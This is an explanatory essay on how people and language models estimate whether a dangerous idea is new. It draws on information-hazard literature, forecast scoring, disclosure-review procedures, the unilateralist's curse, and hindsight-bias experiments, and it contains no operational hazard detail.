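# How well people and AI models judge whether a dangerous idea is new

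## What counts as a novel dangerous idea, and new to whom?

Research in fields such as biology, computer security and artificial intelligence sometimes turns up a true idea that could help someone do great harm. Whoever finds it has to choose whether to publish it, tell a few people or stay silent. *Information Hazards: Why You Should Care and What You Can Do*, a guide from the research group Convergence Analysis, lists several options in between, including releasing only part of the idea and watching whether anyone else is getting close to it.

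Whether to keep a dangerous idea quiet depends largely on who already has it. Silence about something every specialist knows protects almost nobody, but an idea that the finder assumes everyone has had may never have appeared in print. The finder therefore has to guess how new the idea is, usually with little evidence, because asking around would spread it. A language model can also act as a novelty judge, making the same guess alone or with a literature search. Assessing these guesses first requires defining "dangerous idea" and "new".

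### Information, idea and attention hazards

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom leaves aside false information, though it can also do harm. Convergence Analysis points out that, because the definition requires only a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group prefers "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology.

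Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. His example of an idea hazard is the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to start others working on it.

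An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to an idea that is already public but little noticed. Someone who wants to do harm must search countless possible methods for the ones most likely to succeed, and pointing out a few strong candidates shortens that search even if all of them are already published. Bostrom adds that concealment can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea may conclude that it is worth having. *Inoculating Science Against Potential Pandemics and Information Hazards* (2018) omits citations to hazards that are already public, on the grounds that each citation makes dangerous details a little easier for anyone to find.

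The Convergence Analysis guide argues that the possibility of nuclear weapons is no longer worth keeping secret, because practically everybody knows about it, and that effort is better spent on controlling nuclear materials. This does not really conflict with Bostrom. Extra attention adds risk only where people were not already paying attention, and an idea in an obscure journal can gain far more new attention than the atomic bomb can. So the fact that an idea is already public does not settle whether drawing attention to it is risky.

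### Three meanings of "new"

People who call an idea new may mean one of three things. The idea may have documented novelty, which means it appears in no accessible record. It may have low obviousness, which means it is hard to reach from what people knew before. Or it may have a long lead time, which means others would take a long time to reach it if the finder said nothing.

Patent offices have long tested documented novelty and obviousness separately. At the European Patent Office (EPO), the "state of the art" is everything made available to the public before the filing date, whether in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. An invention outside that record has documented novelty but can still be obvious. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), which guide examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, an invention that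 nobody has disclosed still gets no patent if the step from earlier work would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. That person is a legal fiction who knows all the relevant earlier work and has ordinary creativity. Examiners have to imagine this person's view after reading the solution, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a solution as more predictable once one knows it.

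The same guidelines quote a warning from the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *KSR v. Teleflex* that in many fields there may be "little discussion of obvious techniques or combinations", so examiners should not rely too heavily on published articles. If a literature search for a dangerous idea finds nothing, it may be that nobody has had the idea, that many people have had it but thought it too obvious to write up, or that the people who had it saw the danger and kept quiet.

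A made-up, harmless example shows how an idea can be new in one of the three senses but not in another. A piano tuner finds that a strip of felt, cut to a certain shape, cures a rattle in one discontinued model. No manual or forum mentions the trick, so it has documented novelty. It is also obvious, since any competent tuner who met the rattle would try felt within the hour. But only forty of these pianos survive, most of them unplayed in museums, so the lead time is long, and twenty years may pass before another tuner meets the problem. If a film made the model fashionable and a factory started building it again, the lead time would fall to weeks, though the trick would still be undocumented and obvious. If instead a workshop notebook from 1911 described the same strip of felt, and was scanned and online but in a language few tuners read, the trick would no longer have documented novelty,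 but the lead time would hardly change.

Lead time depends on how many people are looking for an idea as well as on how hard it is to find. If *n* people work on a problem independently, and each has a chance *p* of reaching the idea in a given year, the chance that at least one of them reaches it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hard idea with *p* at 1%, five people have about a 5% chance each year and an expected wait of about 20 years. With 300 people, the chance rises to about 95%. Real researchers read the same papers and follow the same leads, so their chances are not independent, and the true figure for a large group will usually be lower. Even so, a finder who considers only the difficulty of an idea can be badly wrong about the lead time.

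The Convergence Analysis guide has a related term, "counterfactual rarity", which means roughly how few people already have the information or will soon have it anyway. The guide suggests worrying about information only if it is both potent and rare in this sense. That seems reasonable as a quick filter. But the term combines present knowledge with future discovery, and measuring anyone's judgment requires different evidence for each. A search or survey can reveal something about what people know now, but finding out when others would have discovered the information requires waiting or a good substitute for waiting.

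### New to whom

A person's feeling that an idea is new is poor evidence that it is new to anyone else, because an idea others have already had can feel just as new as one nobody has had. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, so far as anyone knows, are new in human history. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's comparison is creative even though Shakespeare made it first.

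Whether a dangerous idea is new matters most for the people who might use it, and they differ greatly in knowledge and resources. A state weapons programme may hold classified work that no outside search would find, and it can pay a team to fill gaps. A lone specialist knows the published literature and much of the field's unwritten craft. An untrained person may not even know what terms to search for. The same idea can be already known to the programme, something the specialist could work out in a week, and out of reach for the untrained person.

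*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the risk of sharing an easily discovered hazard depends on who the likely bad actors are. If they are few and highly sophisticated, it can be shared widely, because they probably have it already or soon will, and defenders gain from knowing it. If they are many and unsophisticated, it hardly matters that any expert would think of the idea, and publishing it can be risky because many of them would not think of it on their own.

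A group can also have a dangerous idea without being able to use it. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They compare many hazards to a puzzle, in which a single piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. That piece can be an experimental result or the unwritten skill of carrying out a technique. A new idea may therefore be of little use to a group that lacks money, equipment or skill, so the idea's novelty to the group and the danger from that group need separate estimates.

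A usable question about novelty therefore has to name the group, what its members know at the start, and a period. An example is "Will at least one trained specialist outside the finder's team, working only from what was public in June 2026, reach this idea by June 2029?" Unlike "Is this new?", this question has an answer that can be checked, at least in principle, and it can be given a probability.

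### What makes a probability estimate good

Weather forecasters worked out most of the theory for judging such estimates. One requirement is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the ideas a judge gives a 70% chance of rediscovery, about 70% should be rediscovered. Another requirement is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A judge can have one without the other. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that a model which always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

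The usual summary measure comes from Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take a judge who gives two ideas an 80% chance of rediscovery:

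- Someone does rediscover the first idea: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Nobody rediscovers the second idea: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The average is 0.34. Saying 50% both times would have earned 0.25, so on these two cases the judge did worse than a coin.

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion, as Brier intended. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating confidence or hedging towards the middle therefore worsens the expected score.

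The base rate matters so much because of the remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*). Brier's example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions. Those forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale (his original ran from 0 to 2). A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the real forecasts deserve credit only for the improvement on that, which forecasters call skill.

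When an event is very common or very rare, a forecaster with no skill can get a low (good) score by always predicting the base rate. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, includes forecasts of an event that happened in 90.2% of cases. A constant forecast of 0.902 scored 0.088 without using any information about individual cases. Similarly, if nine in ten of the ideas that worried finders bring forward were already known, a judge that always answered "90% likely to be known" would score 0.09 but would not help identify the new ones.

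Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, rain fell only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster put it below 20%. The forecaster was far too confident of rain but could clearly tell wet occasions from dry ones, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. Recent language models show a similar pattern. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on scientific hypotheses, half of which were supported. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four, yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering 50%. Further training that rewarded good probabilities improved both calibration and discrimination, but only the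 improvement in calibration carried over to new subjects. Training a novelty judge on harmless fields may therefore not make it better at telling new ideas from old ones in dangerous fields.

A forecast can also score well without being useful. The verification guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone make a decision. According to the guide, when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often can be justified, although a score based on squared errors penalizes this heavily. Wrong estimates of novelty also differ in how serious their consequences are. It is cleaner for the forecaster to give an honest probability and for whoever decides on disclosure to weigh those consequences.

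### Disclosure review

A disclosure review is a deliberate decision on whether, how and to whom to release possibly dangerous knowledge. The simplest kind is a conversation. In *Info Hazard Guidance for Biosecurity Discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise people to consult others, ideally senior ones, before they act, because even if twenty-four people each find an idea and keep it to themselves, a twenty-fifth can still release it irreversibly. In a 2017 podcast, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended starting with three trusted people and widening the circle slowly.

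The AI company Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* sorts information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for a loosely bounded group; and public.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller review procedure for the biosecurity centre at RAND, the American research organisation. The lead researcher assesses the hazard while drafting the proposal, again in more detail within eight weeks of the project's start, and once more before publication. The more detailed assessment covers how novel and accessible the information is, who is likely to misuse it, and the likely consequences. The centre's leadership makes the decision, and for hard cases it can convene a board of internal and external experts, which advises but has no veto. The possible outcomes range from full publication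 to not doing the research at all. Intermediate options include publishing without the hazardous methods or data and sharing the work with selected people who need to know.

Starting early also helps avoid a late attempt at secrecy, which Lewis and colleagues warn can backfire because a public quarrel over whether a result should have been published draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches worry the experts. Sharing a result with only a few people is also hard to undo. One of RAND's expert advisers said that once the government has information, even on a need-to-know basis, its further spread is very difficult to control.

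## How much does a disclosure decision depend on the novelty estimate?

Staying silent about a dangerous idea delays its spread until somebody else finds and shares it. Bakerlee and Alexanian make a rough estimate of how much that delay matters, using a hypothetical bioweapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If its finder says nothing, others will find it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the danger lasts for 20 of the 30 years. If everyone learns of it today, the danger lasts for all 30, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to time, the early release increases the total risk by half of 5%, or 2.5%.

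The guidance mistakenly calls this 2.5 percentage points of added risk. The 5% is a share of the total risk, so the increase is 2.5% of that total. If the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years is 4%, early release raises it to 4.1%, not 6.5%. The smaller increase is still serious, because raising the chance of an event that kills ten million people by 0.1 percentage points adds 10,000 expected deaths.

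More generally, if *s* is the idea's share of the risk, *H* the period in years and *T* the lead time, early release adds *s* × *T*/(*H* − *T*) of the total risk. With a lead time of two years, that is 5% × 2/28, or about 0.36%. With 20 years, it is 5% × 20/10, or 10%, which is 28 times as much.

Part of that gap arises only because the example fixes the share at 5%. An idea others would find only in year 20 then has to cause all its expected harm in the last ten years, which makes it more dangerous per year than an idea others would find in year 2. It may be more natural to fix the danger per year. In the original example that is 5% spread over 20 years, or 0.25% of the total risk per year, so each year of lead time lost to early release adds 0.25%.

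| Lead time | Years of exposure if the finder stays silent | Added risk, share fixed at 5% | Added risk, danger per year fixed at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 | 0.36% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 20 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 years | 10 | 10% | 5% |

Real finders don't know the lead time. If the danger per year is constant, the expected harm from early release depends on the average lead time, and a small chance of a long one can make up most of that average. Suppose a finder gives an 80% chance that others will have the idea in one year and a 20% chance that they will need 20 years. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 years, and four of those years come from the unlikely case. The finder can honestly say that others will probably have the idea within a year, but using one year as the lead time would understate the expected harm almost fivefold. Long delays happen even with ideas that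 seem simple afterwards. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace.

### Adding defences to the calculation

The calculation assumes that the date of rediscovery is known, that nobody dangerous already has the idea, and that the danger is constant, although Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more hazardous as the techniques for using it get cheaper. Its most important omission is the defences that people might build once they know about the threat.

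A simple extension shows how much this matters. Suppose that once an idea is public, defenders take a few years to build a defence that removes a fraction *e* of the danger. If no attacker has the idea yet, publishing now still increases the risk, because defenders would have built the same defence after the later rediscovery. The world gets *T* extra years of reduced danger, equivalent to (1 − *e*)*T* years of full danger. If attackers already have the idea in secret, silence leaves the defenders ignorant for *T* more years, and publishing saves the equivalent of *eT* years of full danger. With a chance *q* that attackers already have it, the expected change from publishing is

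(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)*T* − *qeT* = (1 − *q* − *e*)*T*.

So publishing reduces the risk when *q* + *e* is greater than 1. If a software patch removes 90% of the danger, publishing is the better choice when the chance that attackers already know the flaw is above 10%. If the best available defence removes only 20%, that chance must be above 80%. In this model, the lead time determines how much is at stake, but the choice between publishing and silence depends on how likely attackers are to have the idea already and how much of the danger the defence removes. Telling only the defenders does at least as well as either option, provided they don't leak the idea, because they can prepare a defence before attackers find it.

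Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use similar factors to explain why computer security and biology treat disclosure differently. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well have already found a given one. In biology, some viruses have resisted decades of vaccine research. Physical systems can be slow to fix too. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key locks of large buildings and wrote that, short of replacing the system, nothing simple would fully prevent its use. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing the disclosure habits of computer security, because they expect openness to improve security less in AI.

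Defenders do not always need the dangerous details. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Organisations can switch without knowing what the weaknesses are, so a warning without details provides much of the defensive benefit, though attackers also learn from it that there is something to find.

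The novelty of these findings does not guarantee that others will take long to reach them. The technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But the two companies' joint statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, another laboratory with comparable models might soon find them too, and the companies noted that American labs are not the only ones.

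### Who still lacks the idea

The extended calculation treats attackers as a single group that either has the idea or lacks it. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between a few sophisticated attackers and many unsophisticated ones, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose any competent specialist would find an idea within a week. Five well-staffed state programmes would probably all have it already, so they would learn nothing from publication. Among 1,000 untrained people who want to do harm, perhaps one in fifty would think of it unaided. Publication could raise the number who have it from 20 to 1,000, even though a specialist would call the idea equally obvious for both groups.

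Not all of those 1,000 people could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. The right test of novelty is therefore whether people in that zone already have the idea. An expert who thinks "everyone knows this" is mostly judging what other experts know, and those experts are often above the zone.

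Some evidence suggests that capable groups can miss ideas that seem obvious to specialists. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly voiced concern about how simple they were to produce. According to Lewis and colleagues, the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols similarly suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful, and inspired its own programme. Al-Qaeda and Japan had both lacked the general idea that such weapons were worth pursuing. People remember these two cases because something happened, so the cases don't show how often warnings have this effect.

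Disclosure policies commonly advise discussing concepts openly and withholding technical details. This works well when the hardest piece of the puzzle, to use Lewis and colleagues' image, is technical, but it protects very little when the hardest piece is the concept itself, as with some idea hazards. A finder has to estimate the novelty of the concept and the method separately, and the hardest step may differ for each kind of actor.

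Even a published idea can be new to most of the people who might misuse it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt makes this point in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, using the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. He writes that synthetic biologists already knew such viruses could be made, because researchers had built far larger genomes. Most people would not have made that connection on their own, but news coverage of horsepox told them it was possible.

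Esvelt describes repeating hazardous information that is already public as a tragedy of the commons, because each citation or link seems nearly harmless to the person adding it. He does not measure how much each repetition helps a would-be attacker, which must vary greatly between a footnote and a front-page story.

### The costs of needless secrecy

Staying silent about a well-known idea because it seems new also does harm, since it gives up the benefits of discussion and protects nobody. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish list several such losses in their essay *Bioinfohazards*. Researchers who have not heard about a danger may handle it carelessly, and outsiders cannot object to risky work they don't know about. In 1972, for example, a graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plans for moving genes between organisms, and another scientist objected, raising dangers the laboratory had not fully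 thought through. Secrecy can also keep talented people out of a field, because from outside it looks as though nobody is working on the problem.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Finders can be wrong about the danger, and Lewis and colleagues give the example of a supposedly new botulinum toxin. It was reported to resist existing antitoxins, but other laboratories examined it and found that it did not. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence in encryption comes from decades of open attempts to break it. She accepts that researchers should disclose threats to working systems carefully, especially when repairs take time, but opposes slowing the research. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company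 that sells encryption products, though her argument about scrutiny is standard in her field.

Secrecy can also make a whole field's priorities hard to question. The effective altruism movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on one of its forums, complains that junior researchers defer to senior ones whose reasons they never hear. Its example is stockpiling high-grade respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and they would last about five years. Governments would want strong reasons for spending that much, but advocates who worry about engineered pathogens may feel unable to give theirs.

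Commenters on the post doubted that the problem was so general. One argued that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents justify most of the same policies, so advocates seldom need to describe deliberate attacks. Another, who led a biosecurity grant programme, thought that time, donor relations and public relations also limited openness, and were easier to deal with than information hazards. Gregory Lewis similarly replied to Crawford and colleagues that discretion in biosecurity often has more to do with political sensitivity than with hazardous information. Even perfect novelty estimates would therefore leave some of the losses that people attribute to caution about dangerous ideas.

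Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that their caution makes it harder to think well and to bring in new people, but argue that the details of a particular threat rarely change what defenders should do. Cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccine methods would help against a wide range of pathogens. Their argument seems right for a reading group of newcomers, the guidance's main audience. It is less convincing for someone who must choose between defences against different threats, and the guidance allows careful disclosure to such people.

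### When many people find the same idea

So far we have assumed that the finder decides alone. If an idea is obvious, other people will face the same decision without knowing about one another, and any one of them can release it. Suppose 25 people find an idea and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that nobody publishes is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 72%.

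Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning people might behave like this. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If publishing would do harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, a single finder publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to about 50% with four finders and 58% with five. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards publishing, because it takes only one person with an overly optimistic estimate. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, applied the argument to biotechnology, where one scientist in a hundred going ahead with work best left alone may be enough to cause a disaster.

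Frequent rediscovery shortens the lead time that silence can protect. It also increases the number of people who must all stay silent, so the secret is less likely to last even that long. If each finder has a 5% chance of publishing, an idea found by two people has about a 10% chance of getting out, compared with about 72% for one found by 25 people.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish an idea, even an obvious one, should disregard whether others will publish it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They interviewed one of two master's students at Brown University who had acted on something like the view that the finder of an obvious idea might as well publish it. In 2019, when OpenAI was holding back the full version of its language model GPT-2, the students replicated it and published their version to show that a malicious group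 could do the same and that partial release was futile.

The two ways of counting disagree because one finder's decision changes the chance of release much less than a norm that all the finders adopt. If one of the 25 finders decides never to publish, the chance of release falls only from 72% to 71%. If all 25 adopt a norm that cuts each person's chance of publishing from 5% to 0.5%, it falls to 12%. A lone finder with no influence over the others would forecast the lead time wrongly by ignoring their likely behaviour. A journal, a funder or a large laboratory sets rules for many potential finders, so it would be circular for it to excuse one publication by pointing to the next, which its rules also affect. A useful novelty estimate would therefore separate the chance that attackers find the idea themselves from the chance that another researcher publishes it.

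The number of finders also affects how far a person should trust their own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most favourable, since that is when their choice makes the difference. In one version of the model, both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero, but with two people the best threshold is 0.54 and with four it is 1. Publishing an obvious idea does less harm, because others would soon have it anyway, but an apparently good case for publishing it deserves more suspicion. If an idea is obvious and still absent from the literature, several people may have found it and decided against releasing it.

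The physicist Joseph Rotblat had to decide whether to disclose a dangerous idea in 1939, when he realised that uranium fission might produce an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he assumed correctly that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He had judged the idea's novelty well, but he came to regret overestimating the German threat.

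To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone. They can pool their reasoning, correct their own estimates as above, or defer to a vote or an institution. Pooling reasoning about a dangerous idea may spread the idea, so one fallback is to imagine how a majority of those able to publish would vote. This requires guessing who those people are, which again depends on the novelty estimate.

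Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the principle would have worked well in the past, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this doubt with examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Its author accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution, which weakens the objection for dangerous ideas. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that modern science, which gives prizes for being first, may restrain its members less than older institutions did.

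Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such safeguards. A dangerous idea posted online goes through no later testing.

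## Does knowing an idea make it look more obvious than it was?

Anyone who estimates how new an idea is already knows the idea, and has to imagine what people who don't know it would think of. Psychologists study the errors this causes under two names, hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge. The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or would work out. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, regard hindsight bias as roughly the curse of knowledge applied to one's earlier self.

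### Guessing how an event looked beforehand

The founding experiments come from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as Britain's war of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so most were told something false.

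Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In every one, people rated an outcome as more likely if they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In one run on the Gurka war, students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who thought the British had won put it at 57%.

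Which side students believed had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, when a finder looks back through the literature, the few papers that lead towards the idea may stand out, and the hundreds that lead elsewhere may no longer seem relevant.

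Two further experiments were closer to the finder's situation. In one, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that outcome 9.2 points more than students who had not read it. In the other, 94 students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and knowing an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8, so trying to ignore the outcome had removed little of its effect.

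Fischhoff favours the explanation that people combine an outcome with what else they know about an event as soon as they hear it, so they have no separate earlier view to return to. He also compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance would get lost. He accepts that it could be rational for an outcome to seem somewhat more likely once it is known, because the outcome is evidence about what was likely all along. But this does not explain why the students who tried to reproduce an uninformed view could not do so.

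Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants reproduced the result of the second experiment, with an effect of *d* = 0.60. Here *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, so at 0.60 an average answer in the higher group exceeds about 73% of the answers in the lower one. Two replications from 2024 and 2025, which also looked at symptoms of depression, did not find the bias. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the 2021 study also reproduced a related experiment from 1977, with 608 participants and *d* = 0.40. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's own task is therefore uncertain, but similar errors appear in quite different tasks.

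### Predicting people who lack the answer

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether the error would persist when money was at stake. They first had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from financial reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and estimated the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, but their estimates shifted towards those figures.

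Camerer and colleagues measured the drift with a weight, *w*:

estimate = *w* × (the real answer) + (1 − *w*) × (what uninformed people think).

If *w* is 0, the person has ignored the private knowledge completely, and if it is 1, the person assumes that everybody shares it. Suppose the uninformed students predicted earnings of $2 a share and the company earned $3. An informed student who guesses that the others said $2.40 has a *w* of 0.4.

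The bias persisted even though students earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Those who also learned the right answer after each guess did no better than those who did not. Trading cut the bias in students' estimates by about half in two experiments, where groups of nine informed students bought and sold assets that paid out whatever the uninformed group had predicted. Less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased, and they made about 56% of the bids and offers, slightly more than their share.

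Everyone in these markets already knew the answer, so a few people who already know a dangerous idea could in principle pool their estimates in a similar way without telling anyone else. But Camerer and colleagues could pay the traders because they had already collected the uninformed group's predictions. Collecting such predictions about a dangerous idea may give the idea away.

An experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues is probably the closest laboratory equivalent to estimating a lead time. Fourteen students had up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required an insight, and 99 other people predicted how long one of the students would take. About half the predictors knew the solution. Predictors earned a cent for each second they predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. The researchers had in mind a firm that wants to keep refining an invention but fears a competitor will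 find it first.

Six of the fourteen solved the puzzle. The average time was 422 seconds, with each failure counted as ten minutes. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds on average, and those who knew it guessed 216, or 23% less. Both groups guessed too low, although the payment rule may have encouraged caution. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

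A second experiment used pairs of alternating pictures that differed in one detail, such as the shadow of a helicopter. Only 20% of uninformed viewers found the difference, though it is hard to miss once someone points it out. Students who had not been told the difference guessed that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it, while students who knew it guessed 58%.

Thirteen students found the difference on their own, and on average they guessed that 63% of the others would too. The uninformed students who had not found it guessed 22%, which was almost exactly right. A person who discovers a dangerous idea is more like one of the thirteen than like someone who is given the answer. Finding the answer yourself is some evidence that others could find it, but these students greatly overestimated how many would. They were not randomly assigned to find it, so part of the gap may also come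 from the kind of people they were.

People tend not to realise that knowing an answer makes them worse at predicting whether others will find it. In the puzzle experiment, 53 students could link their pay to a predictor who knew the solution or to one who didn't, and 33 chose one who knew. In the picture experiment, 19 of 66 participants gave up 50 cents to learn the difference before predicting, and none of them predicted accurately enough to earn anything. An organisation may make the same mistake when it asks the person who knows most about an idea to judge how easily others would reach it.

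Expertise can have a similar effect. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Hinds, in which experts at using a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to learn it. To judge whether an untrained person could reach an idea, it may help to ask someone who learned the field recently and still remembers what was difficult.

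### The test in patent law

The patent test of obviousness is very close to the question a finder faces, and a 1966 case about a plough shows how easily judges can get it wrong. An inventor named Graham had rearranged the shank and hinge of a chisel plough so that it broke less often, though nobody at the time fully understood why it worked. When the patent reached the US Supreme Court, his lawyer suggested that the shank could now flex along its whole length. The Court held that a person of ordinary skill who knew that more flexing was useful would immediately see what to do.

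But the inventor's insight was that more flexing would be useful. The Court treated this insight, the hardest part of the invention, as part of the problem to be solved, so the rest looked easy. The same opinion warned against hindsight. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, discuss the case as an example of the courts' inconsistency. Someone who finds a dangerous idea can make the same mistake by reasoning that anyone who asked a certain question would quickly see the answer, when hardly anyone has thought to ask that question.

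Mandel (2006) ran the first experiment on hindsight in patent decisions, reported in *Patently Non-Obvious*. According to Lunney and Johnson, law students read roughly one page on a problem and earlier related inventions. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the real solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. The other was how to make a fishing lure taste salty, which was solved by mixing salt into the plastic.

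Among students who had not seen the solution, 24% thought that a solution to the baseball problem would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who had seen the marked ball. For the lure, the shares were 23% and 59%. Mandel also found that jury instructions explaining hindsight bias and warning against it did not reduce the effect.

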